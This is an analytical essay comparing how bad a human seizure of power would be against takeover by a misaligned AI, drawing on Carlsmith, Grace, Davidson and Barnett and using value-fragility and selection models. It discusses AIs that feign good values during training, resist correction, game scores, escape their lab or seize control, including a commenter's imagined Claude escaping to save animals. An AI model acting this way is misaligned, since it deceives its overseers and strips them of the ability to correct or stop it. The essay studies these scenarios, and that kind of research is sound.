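### Why Carlsmith does not accept the conclusion

Carlsmith does not endorse the deeper atheism, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks that "tons of humans" would do "way better-than-paperclips", both by not killing everyone and by making the future a nice place to live. He treats the bleak result as a reason to question its premises, each of which is open to doubt. A fact about human psychology, such as partial convergence on reflection, could also soften the conclusion. He also suggests that if small differences between humans turn out not to ruin the future, people should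 be slower to assume that every small error in an AI's values would.

In the next essay of the series, Carlsmith separates two fears that people often combine: that an AI will kill everybody and take what they own, and that it will use the rest of the universe for things nobody else values. An agent can justify one fear without the other. For example, a strict utilitarian might share most of the evaluator's ideas about what is good but still have reason to kill everyone, since human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

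Carlsmith thinks niceness would stop most humans, by which he means giving some weight to what other agents want because they want it. He describes an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer that belonged to much slower aliens, whose society he disliked. Yudkowsky assumed that Fridman was too nice to slaughter them all while escaping, and Fridman eventually agreed. Yudkowsky thinks niceness is a product of human evolution that AIs won't have by default, and Carlsmith says he may be right.

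Niceness also weakens the fragility premise, because a nice ruler's values refer to other people's values. A commenter on the earlier essay argued that this link keeps the two sets of values from diverging at the extremes. Suppose the ruler lets the evaluator decide what happens to 1% of all resources and does something harmless but worthless with the other 99%. An evaluator whose values are proportional to resources then gets a retained share of 0.01, however strange the ruler's own tastes are. The commenter added that this works only with the right human, since a person might stop caring about others while reflecting.

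Carlsmith's other response concerns the balance of power. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend all their spare money on paperclips. Their neighbours could live beside them as peacefully as people already live beside stamp collectors and fans of noise music. He uses the sect to argue that people who want different things usually get along because laws, rivals and property limit what each can do, so they never have to find out what their neighbours would do with total control. He doesn't predict that misaligned AIs will be like the sect. Dividing power among many agents also wouldn't be enough if none of them cared about anything worthwhile. For example, a world shared by AIs that want staples and AIs that want thumbtacks might be little better than one full of paperclips.

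This partly explains why both outcomes look frightening, since each removes the limits that make differences in values tolerable. It doesn't help the evaluator choose between them.

### Barnett's view

Barnett holds something close to the deeper atheism. He called himself a hardcore moral anti-realist in the discussion of his post on unaligned AIs, and he wrote in the comments on Carlsmith's essay that he doesn't put much faith in human values. He thinks humans are highly unlikely to converge naturally on very similar values. He expects that whether humans or AIs replace him after he dies, they won't further his goals, even in the very long run.

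Barnett was replying to Greenblatt, who is willing to leave much of his moral reflection to other humans but not to unaligned AIs. Barnett asked what about the human species justified deferring to its other members. He suspects that many people have a deep intuition that nearly all moral value comes from within the human species. This would explain why they talk so much about "human values" and why they would clearly prefer computer copies of human minds to AIs built from scratch. Greenblatt answered that he guessed the loss would be smaller under humans.

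Barnett also rejects the idea that people can keep their values dominant by delaying AI. Without new technology, everyone alive today will die within decades, and the next generation will take over with its own values. He notes that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural movement 500 years ago, so a utilitarian can't count on it existing 500 years from now. AI might replace today's people sooner, but it might also let some of them live much longer. He concludes that those who want to preserve today's values should try to keep today's people alive. Shah found this puzzling. He replied that many future people will be closer to him in values than many people alive now, and that it seems far better to spread the values one cares about.

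Barnett is right that species membership justifies nothing by itself. Greenblatt already concedes this by preferring altruistic aliens to paperclip-loving humans. But an evaluator can use membership as evidence, much as an insurer uses a driver's age. If most humans have some compassion and the AI may or may not have any, the evaluator has a reason to favor the human without thinking that humans are special. To answer this, Barnett needs a reason to think that being human is a poor guide to the traits that matter, or that the AI is likely to have them too, and anti-realism doesn't provide one.

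### The population-growth objection

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Barnett argued that if adding powerful agents with different values to the world is always bad for those already in it, then ordinary population growth must be bad for them too, because each new person dilutes everyone else's influence. Someone among today's 8 billion people has a tenth of the relative power they would have among 800 million, but Barnett doubted that they would be better off in the less populated world. He also didn't think it would obviously be worse to live among 80 billion agents of human ability, 90% of them AIs. He made exceptions for AIs that were warlike, cut off from human culture or inclined to unite against humans.

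A commenter replied that Carlsmith's argument was about Extremistan, while population growth belongs to Mediocristan. Alice might ruin everything by Bob's standard if she ruled the universe, but as his neighbour she probably makes his life slightly better. Both want the atmosphere to keep its oxygen, for example, and most people care about one another to some extent. The commenter guessed that about 1% of people are sociopaths and that they already do a good deal of damage. The commenter would dread a tenfold growth in population if all the new people were sociopaths.

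Barnett thought this overstated the role of kindness. He said people are mostly selfish, if concern for family and friends counts as selfishness. They still trade and obey the law, because a person who cheats soon has nobody to deal with. In a fully selfish world, charitable giving might fall from 3% of the economy to nothing, but trade would continue.

Another commenter asked how a person with so little faith in human values could welcome more humans. Barnett answered that growth brings innovation and trade, which make each person richer even as their share of the total falls. He would choose an America with the values of the 1950s and four times the income over the America of the 2020s. When the commenter pointed out that over a very long future, a slower path might bring the same wealth and leave each person's values with a larger share, Barnett said that he would be dead by then.

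His objection works against anyone who thinks that different values are dangerous under all conditions. It applies much less to the stranger or the AI, because neither needs to trade with anyone. Both benefits that Barnett relies on, trade and the rule of law, depend on other people having something to offer or some way to retaliate. A commenter's toy example has the same limit. If everyone wanted tasty food only for themselves, each person would be a paperclipper to all the others, yet they could all agree to build an AI that fed everyone. A ruler who wanted the same thing would have no reason to agree.

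### Whether both are equally far

One commenter on the essay said that giving part of the future to an average human's reflective values or to a paperclip maximiser had "roughly the same value to me, i.e. zero". To show what most people would want, the commenter linked to a newspaper story about a British lottery winner who spent £9.7 million on drugs and parties. Another reader found that the man had given £1 million each to his mother, his aunt and his sister. A third complained that a lottery winner in a tabloid is hardly representative of humanity.

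The deeper atheist's argument supports this equality only if extremal Goodhart holds in full for both agents. If the stranger's values and the AI's values have both lost all correlation with the evaluator's, then neither future is better than a random one, and the AI's greater strangeness makes no difference. But the stranger's values might keep some correlation that the AI's have lost, or both might keep some. Then one future could be much worse than the other, even if both are very poor.

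For example, suppose the stranger's future has a retained share of 0.001 and the AI's has 0.00001. Both lose at least 99.9% of the achievable value, but the stranger's future is a hundred times better. The gap between them is only 0.00099 of the best future, but if the best future would be worth a million times as much as a good future confined to Earth, the gap is worth as much as 990 of those Earth-only futures.

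Even in the cases that make humans look like paperclippers, the human's values don't always turn out as bad as the AI's. Carlsmith dislikes experience machines, but he thinks a universe full of bliss would be worth giving up a lot for if the alternative was paperclips. The hedonists could lose 99% of the value under each other's rule and still do far better than under an AI that created no pleasure. For a classical utilitarian, a negative utilitarian who emptied the universe would be no better than a paperclipper whose paperclips feel nothing. But a strict negative utilitarian should have little objection to a universe of pure bliss, because nobody in it suffers. So one person's values can be disastrous by another's standard without the reverse being true.

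Sally comes closest to a tie because, as a complete egoist, she doesn't care whether Bob fills the galaxies with pleasures for himself or an AI fills them with paperclips. She would care only about which was more likely to keep her alive and comfortable.

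## The view that the AI could be the closer of the two

An AI's values need not be further from the evaluator's than a stranger's are. Grace argues that human values cover a region in the space of possible values rather than a single point, because people would probably still differ somewhat after any amount of reflection. An AI could miss the exact values its makers were aiming for and still land inside that region. If it does, she says, the evaluator should expect nothing worse from it than from other humans deciding the future.

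She acknowledges that this could still be a large loss for an evaluator whose own ideal future is far better than anyone else's. But such an evaluator would have the same problem with other people's values even without AI.

Grace thinks that even one person, after reflecting for long enough, could end up with different values depending on accidents of how the reflection went. A slightly misaligned AI might then have the same values as some version of the evaluator, so Grace takes these accidents as a reason to tolerate small errors in an AI. Carlsmith's deeper atheist takes similar accidents as a reason to distrust their own later self.

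Her conclusion requires more than the AI's values falling inside the human region, because that region includes people the evaluator would dread. Suppose nine people in ten would produce a future with a retained share of 0.10, and the tenth would produce one worth nothing. A random stranger's future is then worth 0.09 on average. If training always gives an AI values like the tenth person's, the AI is inside the human region but its future is worth nothing. The AI and the stranger are equal in expectation only if training distributes AIs across the region roughly as humans are distributed.

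The region also has no fixed radius. In a note to the essay, Grace allows that some dimensions might have no room for error, so that any mistake on them would be catastrophic. A reader raised a different worry, that an AI might pick up its developers' values and ignore those of most of humanity. An evaluator who has little in common with AI developers would not be very reassured to hear that the AI's values were human.

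### How far training misses

Grace uses *d* for the distance between the values an AI ends up with and the human values its trainers wanted. If other humans' values are tolerable, *d* doesn't have to be zero, and the question is how large it will be.

She knows of two things that increase *d*. Any set of training examples is finite, so the rule the system learns will differ somewhere from the rule its trainers had in mind. Training might also produce an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the right values so that people will release it. Such an AI's real aims could be almost anything, so *d* would probably be far too large.

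If no such pretender appears, Grace finds it plausible that *d* is very small. People may also learn many of their values from examples, in which case the differences between people come from a similar kind of error and might be of similar size. Developers could also make the learning more accurate than a human upbringing, for instance by supplying more data. AI systems already draw convincing human faces, and she suggests that a system that learned her values equally well might carry them out better than she does. A reader replied that values, unlike faces, can't be seen. The system has to infer them from behaviour, which includes mistakes and lapses, and its trainers have no easy way to check the result.

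Grace returned to the subject in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. She felt most hopeful about this step of the argument for AI risk, the claim that an AI's goals will be bad. One of her interviewers pointed out that a system can understand what people want without wanting it. Because *d* depends on the values the AI acts on, an AI that could describe the evaluator's values perfectly might still have a very large *d*.

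She had doubts about the story of the pretender, in which the AI usually behaves well during training to protect its hidden aims. Training adjusts the system's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, however the system behaves. To protect its aims, the AI would need to know which adjustments would leave them intact, which would require understanding how its own mind works. She could think of replies, such as that good behaviour might lead to smaller adjustments or end the training sooner. She also agreed that later systems might look very different from the language models of the time. She told Hear This Idea that none of her counterarguments was decisive, and her last rough estimate of the chance that AI would destroy the world had been 19%.

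Even if *d* is small, the region argument shows only that the AI is as close as a random stranger. For the AI to be closer, training must place it in a better part of the region than most people occupy, or the ruler must come from a worse part, and Davidson argues that both are true.

### Training for kindness

People fall well short of their own moral standards. Davidson thinks this is because evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life still rewards it, although culture has become better at punishing the cruder forms.

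Developers first train an AI on a huge body of text, which includes plenty of selfishness and malice, and then use human feedback to reward answers that seem kind, honest and helpful. They can monitor an AI far more closely than a society can monitor its members, and they can inspect some of its reasoning, whereas nobody can read a child's thoughts. Davidson adds that no human being has ever received so much reward for good behaviour. He sees a risk that developers will increasingly reward superhuman systems for tricking them. But he points out that developers are at least trying to reward only good behaviour, and evolution had no such aim.

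Davidson's claim is about what an AI would want power for, not whether it would seek power. He notes that humans seek power a great deal, and that a superhuman AI may find it easy to get.

Davidson also doubts that an AI would care about things no human could recognise. He thinks the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that people and AIs both learn, so even an AI that seized power would probably pursue something people understand and mostly approve of. He considers the objection that new knowledge can overturn a whole way of valuing things. People a thousand years ago might have said that God was the only good, but that moral view didn't survive later intellectual progress. As an AI learns, its values could change just as much. Davidson replies that humans who stayed in control would also keep learning, so their values might shift too.

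When Davidson calls these systems good, he means good by human moral standards, and he remarks in passing that these are liberal, Western ones. A subjectivist evaluator has to use their own values instead. If they hold liberal ideals, an AI that follows those ideals consistently could be closer to their values than most people who profess them. An evaluator who believes the universe should glorify God might be closer to a ruler of the same faith, even a hypocritical one. The training argument therefore favours the AI much more for some evaluators than for others.

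The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) has since argued in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should give most high-stakes decisions to AIs, but only after aligning and thoroughly testing them. An AI that has seized power does not meet those conditions.

### Training on automated tasks

Davidson has doubts about his own extrapolation. He based it on systems whose developers had focused on making them helpful, harmless and honest. Internet text is running out, and he expects much of future training to consist of tasks such as playing games, writing software and doing AI research, scored by a program. Such scoring favours whatever makes a system productive.

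He lists some drives that training on automated tasks might produce. The AI might want a clear plan and steady progress from minute to minute. It might dislike running late or doing anything the task doesn't strictly require. These traits are useful in an engineer, but an AI that took over with mainly these drives might fill the future with efficient activity that has almost no value to anyone. A final round of training in kindness might change little, because most of the training would have come from the automated tasks.

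Davidson still expects such an AI to care somewhat about being kind and honest. It might waste large parts of the future while creating a great deal of value in the rest. How much it cared could depend on its original job. An AI for counselling or teaching would probably get a lot of training in kindness, while one for logistics or engineering might get only a little. He suggests developers could train a programming AI inside a simulated company, where it would deal with colleagues and customers and sometimes be scored on how it treated them.

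One commenter on Davidson's note thought the argument worked for systems that learn mostly from text with a little human feedback, but failed for systems that learn mostly from being rewarded for results. The commenter expected developers to move towards the second kind, and gave OpenAI's o1 as an early example. Another commenter replied that training data matters more than the method, so people who control the data can still control the values.

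### Misgeneralised goals and feigned niceness

Several commenters doubted that rewarding kindness produces kindness. One pointed to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system does well in training but learns a goal its trainers didn't intend. For example, a system trained to identify tumours in photographs may instead learn to identify the rulers beside them. The commenter saw no reason to expect such accidental goals to be ones that humans would recognise.

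Another participant replied that this confused two questions. The ruler example shows that an AI may not care about what its trainers want, but Davidson's claim was about understandable goals, and "find the rulers" is one. The first commenter accepted the criticism. They still expected the goals of more complex systems to become harder to put into words, though they knew of no strong evidence for this.

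The participant who drew the distinction offered some evidence against Davidson. Researchers have tried to describe in plain language what a small part of a neural network does, and then to replace that part with something that follows the description. The replacements don't work well, which suggests that the network's concepts don't match ours as neatly as Davidson supposes. But concepts like "happiness" or "friend" could still match well even if the small parts of the network don't.

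The objection from feigned niceness is harder to answer. It holds that a sufficiently capable AI will behave well in training whatever its goals are, because good behaviour brings reward and keeps it safe until it can take over. Evaluators could not then distinguish a paperclip maximiser from an AI with good values, and years of kind behaviour would be almost no evidence of the AI's aims. This is Grace's pretender again. If it is common, Davidson's comparison with evolution loses its force, because a skilled pretender would not give itself away to its trainers the way selfish people often did to their neighbours.

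A similar dispute concerned Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic. One commenter argued that the friendly Claude people talk to is a fictional character, and that the system behind it can play nasty characters too. That system might be like an alien that has landed on Earth and realised that humans will kill it unless it is nice. Another commenter answered that someone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that person. If Claude would stay kind even when it believed it had taken over the world, calling its kindness an act would make no testable difference.

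But a third commenter pointed out that actually having taken over the world is unlike anything in an AI's training, which limits what anyone can learn by watching a model in ordinary conversation. In defence of his view, Davidson noted that bad behaviour by one copy of a model reflects on millions of copies and on the company that made it, so developers have strong reasons to prevent it. This might improve the values that the AI starts with, but no company could hold it to them after it had taken over. A human ruler escapes other people's disapproval in the same way, so the evaluator has to ask how much of the good conduct of both was only a response to being watched.

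### Who seizes power

The ruler and the misaligned AI have both come to power, so the evaluator isn't choosing between an average person and an average AI. Davidson thinks this counts against both.

On the human side, Davidson expects the person who seizes power to be self-obsessed and to have what psychologists call "dark triad" traits, which are narcissism, a cold readiness to manipulate people, and psychopathy. In January 2025 he wrote that people willing to take over were likely to have these traits. By May he had softened this to their being more likely than others to have them. He cites no data on the personalities of rulers in either version. The inference is plausible, since a person who cares about others has more reasons to hold back, but this doesn't show how strong the effect is.

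How people gain power also matters. One commenter on Davidson's note imagined an AI company that fails to protect its model from theft. Control would then go to people willing and able to break into large companies or governments, whom the commenter expected to be worse than a typical AI that takes over. If the company's security held, a much better set of people might end up in charge.

Davidson gives one reason why such rulers might behave better than their rise suggests. People with dark-triad traits often treat others badly as a means to something else, such as money or promotion, and a ruler with secure power and abundant wealth has less to gain from doing so. But he also notes the risk that a ruler is sadistic or wants revenge.

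If an AI takes over, its makers probably failed to align it. How much that failure shows about the AI's values depends on what went wrong.

### Two models of selection

Davidson starts by drawing one curve for how good a human's values might be and another for an AI's. The AI's curve has the higher average, because he expects training to make AIs nicer than people. It is also much wider, because nobody knows what values future AIs will have. He then supposes that only agents with values below a certain threshold seize power.

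Invented numbers show what this does. Let the quality of values follow a normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AIs. Only those below −1 seize power, which is about 16% of humans and 25% of AIs. For a normal distribution with average *m* and standard deviation *s*, the average of those below a cut-off is

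*m* − *s* × (height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off ÷ fraction below it).

For humans this is 0 − 0.242/0.159, or about −1.5. The AIs' cut-off is two-thirds of a standard deviation below their average, which gives 1 − 3 × (0.319/0.252), or about −2.8. AIs are better than humans on average, but the AIs that seize power are worse on average than the humans who do, because the AIs' wider curve extends further down and this kind of selection picks only from the lower end.

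Davidson concludes that this picture is "not quite the right way to think about it", because an agent with excellent long-term goals might still want control of the world to achieve them. A commitment to cooperating, obeying the law and respecting other people's property stops most agents from seizing control. For an AI, the nearest equivalent is corrigibility, a willingness to let humans correct it or shut it down. A takeover shows that training failed to make the AI corrigible, but it is weaker evidence that training failed to give it good values.

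He separates the two because some researchers, particularly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think corrigibility is unnatural for a capable agent, since being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost any goal. That difficulty would not apply to teaching an AI to value happiness or honesty. One commenter on Davidson's note gave the example of a future version of Claude that escapes from its lab to save animals. Some evaluators would still prefer this disobedient AI to a typical power-hungry human.

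In the second model, therefore, selection acts on willingness to defy control. Take the 16% of humans and the 25% of AIs who are most willing. They are on average 1.53 standard deviations above the human average for willingness and 1.27 above the AI average. Suppose that willingness has a correlation of 0.8 with bad values in humans but only 0.3 in AIs. The average quality of the humans who seize power is

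0 − 0.8 × 1.53 = −1.2,

and that of the AIs is

1 − 0.3 × 3 × 1.27 = −0.1.

The AI is now the better of the two. Changing one assumption at a time shows where the result comes from.

| What selection acts on | Humans who seize power | AIs that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| Bad values directly | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| Defiance, correlated 0.8 with bad values in humans and 0.3 in AIs | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Defiance, correlated 0.8 in both | −1.2 | −2.0 |
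| Defiance, correlated 0.3 in both | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Defiance, 0.8 and 0.3, but AIs start with an average of 0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.8 in humans, the AI stays ahead as long as its own correlation is below about 0.58. Its lead also depends on AIs being better than people before selection. Without that advantage, the two would be almost level.

Davidson favours the second model, and the low correlation for AIs fits his view that a takeover is only a moderate sign of bad values, though he gives no figure. He argues that humans and AIs differ because callousness and a hunger for power tend to go together in people, whereas corrigibility and good values are separate aims of AI training, and training can fail at one without failing at the other. But he also says that anyone with ambitious long-term goals has a reason to take over, which applies to human idealists too. If many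 of the people who seize power are idealists, the human correlation is also lower than 0.8.

The correlation between obedience and kindness may not be low for AIs if some of them pretend. If an AI faked everything in training, its obedience and its kindness were both false, and a takeover would reveal both failures at once. One commenter on Davidson's note argued that if alignment is hard, any AI capable of taking over probably has more or less random goals, so we would learn nothing new about its goals from a takeover. In the invented example, this commenter would reject the starting average of 1, and the details of selection would then hardly matter. Davidson asked whether the difficulty of alignment affects how bad a takeover would be or only how likely it is, and was told that it affects both.

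Averages also hide how uncertain the AI's values remain after selection. In the second model, about 48% of the AIs that take over have better values than the average human, compared with 3 or 4% of the human rulers. But about 16% of the AIs fall below −3, compared with fewer than 1% of the human rulers. The many good AIs could make the gamble worthwhile if very bad values lead to a worthless universe. But if such values lead to a universe worse than an empty one, the 16% could outweigh everything else, as a few grudge-holders could among human rulers.

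Davidson wrote in January 2025 that he leaned towards preferring the AI, even on the assumption that it had taken over. By May he leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be "less bad than human takeover". He presents both versions as rough notes.

### Whether an AI with human values is still alien

An AI whose values fall inside the human region would have an alien origin and perhaps an alien way of thinking, but a person could hold its aims. Grace imagines a world full of such AIs, where someone who knew only an agent's intentions couldn't guess whether it was an AI or a human. As with Greenblatt's altruistic aliens, the AI's origin alone gives the evaluator no reason to rate its future lower.

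The claim that a stranger is closer than an alien AI can mean two things. If an AI counts as alien only when its values lie outside the human region, the claim is close to true by definition. It can still fail for an evaluator whose unusual values are near the edge of that region. For example, an AI slightly more altruistic than any human might have more in common with an extremely impartial altruist than a typical person does. If "alien" refers only to the AI's origin, whether the claim is true depends on how often a misaligned AI's values fall inside the region and on which humans the AI is compared with.

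Suppose a random stranger's future has a retained share of 0.10. The AI has a 60% chance of landing inside the region, where its future also has a retained share of 0.10, and otherwise its share is zero. Its average is 0.06, so the evaluator should prefer the random stranger. But if people who seize power average 0.04, the evaluator should prefer the AI to them.

Human-like values can also have the wrong beneficiary, as Bob's do by Sally's standard. An AI might want comfort and admiration for itself and its copies. If the copies felt nothing, an evaluator who cares about experience would see no value in a universe full of them, but would see some in a selfish human's comfort, because the human would feel it.

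A human ruler may not stay inside the region either. A commenter on Davidson's note wrote that anyone who takes over the world will rely on AI to observe, decide and act. The commenter couldn't say whether the mind that resulted if the ruler then merged with the machines through a brain implant would want something good, bad or "just alien and weird".

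## Does the fragility argument count equally against both?

The deeper atheist distrusts every other ruler because they believe that even small differences in values are ruinous. Carlsmith (2024) returned to this belief in *Value fragility and AI takeover* and tried to define it. He calls value fragile if a future optimised intensely for one set of values will be quite low in value by the standard of another set that differs only slightly. This definition applies to any two agents, so if value is always fragile in this sense, the argument counts against the stranger as well as the AI.

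Carlsmith gives some exceptions. Someone who wants there to be at least one paperclip will be happy with the future of someone who wants as many as possible, though not the other way round. People who care mainly about preventing suffering are fairly content with a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks. He thinks neither Yudkowsky's examples nor the abstract argument from extremal Goodhart is enough to determine when value will be fragile, and he asks for a more rigorous treatment.

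Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, cite an AI system trained to play a racing game, which earned a high score without completing the course. Among ordinary players, a high score and a fast finish presumably go together, but they no longer did when the system searched for whatever scored highest. This pattern is called "extremal Goodhart". Whether a ruler's values and an evaluator's diverge in the same way depends on how each of them combines the things they care about. Three made-up models with made-up numbers can illustrate this.

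### Goods that complement one another

Suppose the evaluator cares about four goods, such as happiness, freedom, variety and knowledge, and that each is worth little without the others. If *x*₁ to *x*₄ are the amounts of the four goods, the value of a future is

*x*₁^*w*₁ × *x*₂^*w*₂ × *x*₃^*w*₃ × *x*₄^*w*₄,

where the weights *w* are positive and add up to 1. Doubling all four goods doubles the value, but losing one of them completely reduces it to zero.

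The ruler has a fixed budget, which counts as 1, and multiplies the same goods together with different weights, *v*. An extra unit spent on good *i* raises the logarithm of the ruler's value by *vᵢ*/*xᵢ*. At the ruler's best allocation this ratio is the same for every good, so the ruler spends a fraction *vᵢ* of the budget on good *i*. The evaluator would have spent *wᵢ*. Dividing the evaluator's value for the first allocation by their value for the second gives the retained share:

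∏(*vᵢ*/*wᵢ*)^*wᵢ* = exp(−Σ *wᵢ* ln(*wᵢ*/*vᵢ*)) = exp(−KL(*w*‖*v*)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. It is zero when the two sets are identical and infinite when the ruler gives no weight to something the evaluator wants. The results below assume that the evaluator weights the four goods equally.

| Ruler's weights | Retained share |
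|---|---|
| 0.26, 0.24, 0.26, 0.24 | 99.9% |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 89% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01 | 55% |
| One ten-thousandth on the fourth good, the rest split equally | 17.5% |
| One millionth on the fourth good, the rest split equally | 5.5% |
| Nothing on the fourth good | 0% |

A ruler with weights from 0.40 down to 0.10 cares four times as much about one good as about another. That would be an obvious difference of character, yet the evaluator loses only 11% of the value. Even a ruler who gives the fourth good a weight of 0.01 retains more than half the value. The share falls to zero as that weight approaches zero, but slowly, since each hundredfold cut in the weight divides the share by about three.

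Grace's objection to Yudkowsky fits this model well. She complains that his examples show only that value does not survive having one of its components set to zero, which is an odd thing to call fragility. Human faces would be fragile in the same sense, she says, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical human face. But systems trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might, just as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. She suspects that this was closer to how people in 2009 expected to give an AI its values, and that they kept the conclusion after machine learning had changed the method. She can't describe a slight difference that would be a disaster, and she asks whether it would really be a moral catastrophe if an AI had a slightly different concept of justice, or valued satisfaction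 a little more relative to joy. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a post on the same problem, also notes that Yudkowsky's examples all involve a forgotten dimension of value, although his claim is broader.

In this model, removing a component is very different from perturbing it, as Grace says, and the difference favours the stranger. Nearly all humans put some weight on happiness, freedom and variety, whereas an AI might put none on one of them. But an AI that learned all four goods from human examples, with the weights somewhat wrong, would do about as well as a person with the same weights. And a complete egoist wants these goods only for themselves, so if other people's happiness is one of the evaluator's four goods, an egoist ruler omits it and the share is zero.

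Two assumptions make the model lenient. One is that the weights add up to 1. If the evaluator multiplied the four amounts together without weights, we would raise every share in the table to the fourth power, so 89% would become 61% and 55% would become 9%. The other is that the ruler also multiplies. A ruler who adds the goods together, with weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, does best by spending the entire budget on the first good. The evaluator then gets nothing, even though their weights are almost the same.

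### What happens to whatever the ruler leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied omitted goods more generally. In their model, the world has several attributes, a person wants more of each, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. A robot changes the world to raise a score that includes only some of the attributes. They had AI in mind, but their proofs don't require the robot to be a machine, so they apply equally to a human ruler whose aims leave out some of the attributes.

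Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's score ends up at its lowest possible level. If any were higher, the robot could give up a little of it and use the resources to raise its score. They point out that this doesn't by itself make the result bad.

Their second theorem gives the conditions for disaster. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The optimised world will then end up below any given level of value if that attribute's floor is low enough. The first condition tends to hold when further gains in each attribute are worth less and less relative to the resources they require.

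Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and adds the four together. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. If the system's score includes only revenue and engagement, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly.

In the same formulas, the loss depends heavily on how low an attribute can fall. The designer's best outcome is 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that maximises revenue and engagement produces about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, which is 71% of the best outcome. So when people add goods together, leaving some out ruins the future only if the omitted goods can become seriously bad, but when people multiply goods together, it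 ruins the future even if the omitted goods can fall no lower than zero.

Some gaps in a human ruler's values could lead to very bad outcomes. A ruler who didn't care about animals, prisoners or digital workers might make any of them miserable to save resources. An AI could do the same, but if it had no use for conscious beings, it might leave nobody to suffer, and the worst outcome would then have zero value rather than negative value.

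Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. The robot can keep the omitted attributes at their present levels, or the person can keep revising the robot's score as circumstances change. Revision isn't possible in either outcome compared here, because nobody can correct a ruler or an AI that holds lasting power. But either could still choose to leave alone the things it doesn't care about.

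### Goods that substitute for one another

Anna and Ben are both hedonists. They agree about the value of every experience that anyone has ever had, and both value a unit of computing power that supports an ordinary happy life at 1. Ben rules, and Anna evaluates the outcome. Ben's AI systems find a pattern of computation, hedonium-2, that he values at 1,000 per unit. Anna's favourite pattern is hedonium-1, which she also values at 1,000 per unit. Since the value Ben assigns is proportional to the resources used, and one pleasure can replace another, he has no reason to make anything except hedonium-2.

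Anna's retained share is her value for hedonium-2 divided by 1,000. If she values it at 990, she retains 99%, even though Ben hasn't made any of her favourite. If she values it at 10, she retains 1%. If she thinks hedonium-2 isn't pleasure at all, she retains nothing. She and Ben could discuss food, music and love for years without discovering which of these is true, because they agree about everything they have experienced. Even in the 1% case, Ben's future is ten times as good by Anna's standard as one that uses all its resources for ordinary happy lives.

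Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a similar split between hedonists and people who think that a good life consists of getting what one wants. At present both groups would improve people's health, which helps people enjoy themselves and get what they want. With more advanced technology, a life designed purely for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy. Each side could then think a life worse the closer it came to the other side's ideal.

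These examples suggest that value can't be fragile if the ruler and the evaluator rate every possible future similarly enough. Suppose the evaluator's best future is rated 1 by the evaluator, and the ruler's rating of every possible future is within *ε* of the evaluator's on some common scale. The ruler then rates the evaluator's favourite at 1 − *ε* or more. The ruler will choose a future with at least as high a rating, so the evaluator rates the chosen future at 1 − 2*ε* or more. If the ratings never differ by more than 0.05, the evaluator retains at least 90% of the best future's value, however hard the ruler optimises and however many futures there are to choose from.

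Values that are "slightly different" can therefore ruin the future only if the difference is slight in some other sense. Anna and Ben differ slightly in that they agree about all familiar cases. A mind without boredom differs slightly in that a full description of its values would nearly match a full description of ours. In both cases, one party can choose a future that the two rate very differently. Grace has in mind small errors in every part of a set of values, while in Yudkowsky's examples one part is missing and the rest are intact. This explains much of their disagreement.

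As with Ben, Anna cares only about how she rates the AI's favourite future, not about its other opinions. A human hedonist's favourite is at least likely to be an experience. An AI's favourite could also be an experience, or it could be a kind of computation that involves no experience.

Niceness helps less here than one might hope. Suppose that Anna gets nothing from hedonium-2 and Ben gets nothing directly from hedonium-1, but he gives her satisfaction a tenth of the weight he gives his own. If each unit of resources is worth 1 to him when he spends it on his favourite and 0.1 when he spends it on hers, he still spends everything on his own. If instead each further doubling of either pleasure mattered equally to him, apart from that weight, he would give her about 9% of the resources. Carlsmith thinks niceness can easily make value less fragile, especially where limited resources can satisfy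 people, but he also says someone might want to be nice to every ant and never act on it because of competing priorities.

### Choosing among many options

The last model has only a long list of possible futures, with no particular goods. The evaluator and the ruler each score every future on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A random future is therefore worth 0 to the evaluator on average, which fits the usual view that a random arrangement of matter has no value. If the two scores have a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, a future that the ruler scores at *s* is worth *r* × *s* to the evaluator on average. In a list of a million futures, the highest score on either scale will be about 4.9. The evaluator's own choice would then be worth about 4.9 to the evaluator, and the ruler's choice about 4.9 × *r*, so the retained share is *r*.

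A stranger whose scores had a correlation of 0.6 with the evaluator's would retain 60%, and an AI with a correlation of 0.1 would retain 10%. A longer list makes both futures better but doesn't change these percentages. The model has no sudden drop in value, and the result resembles Alexander's comparison with grip and arm strength, where the person who is best on one measure is still good on the other.

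The result changes if the scores can differ by extreme amounts. One can model the ruler's score as the evaluator's score plus an independent difference. If the difference is normal and as variable as the evaluator's score, the correlation between the two scores is 0.71. But the difference could instead have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. For example, the chance that it exceeds *x* might be 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1. The ruler picks at random from the futures that score highest on the ruler's own scale, and the evaluator would do the same on theirs.

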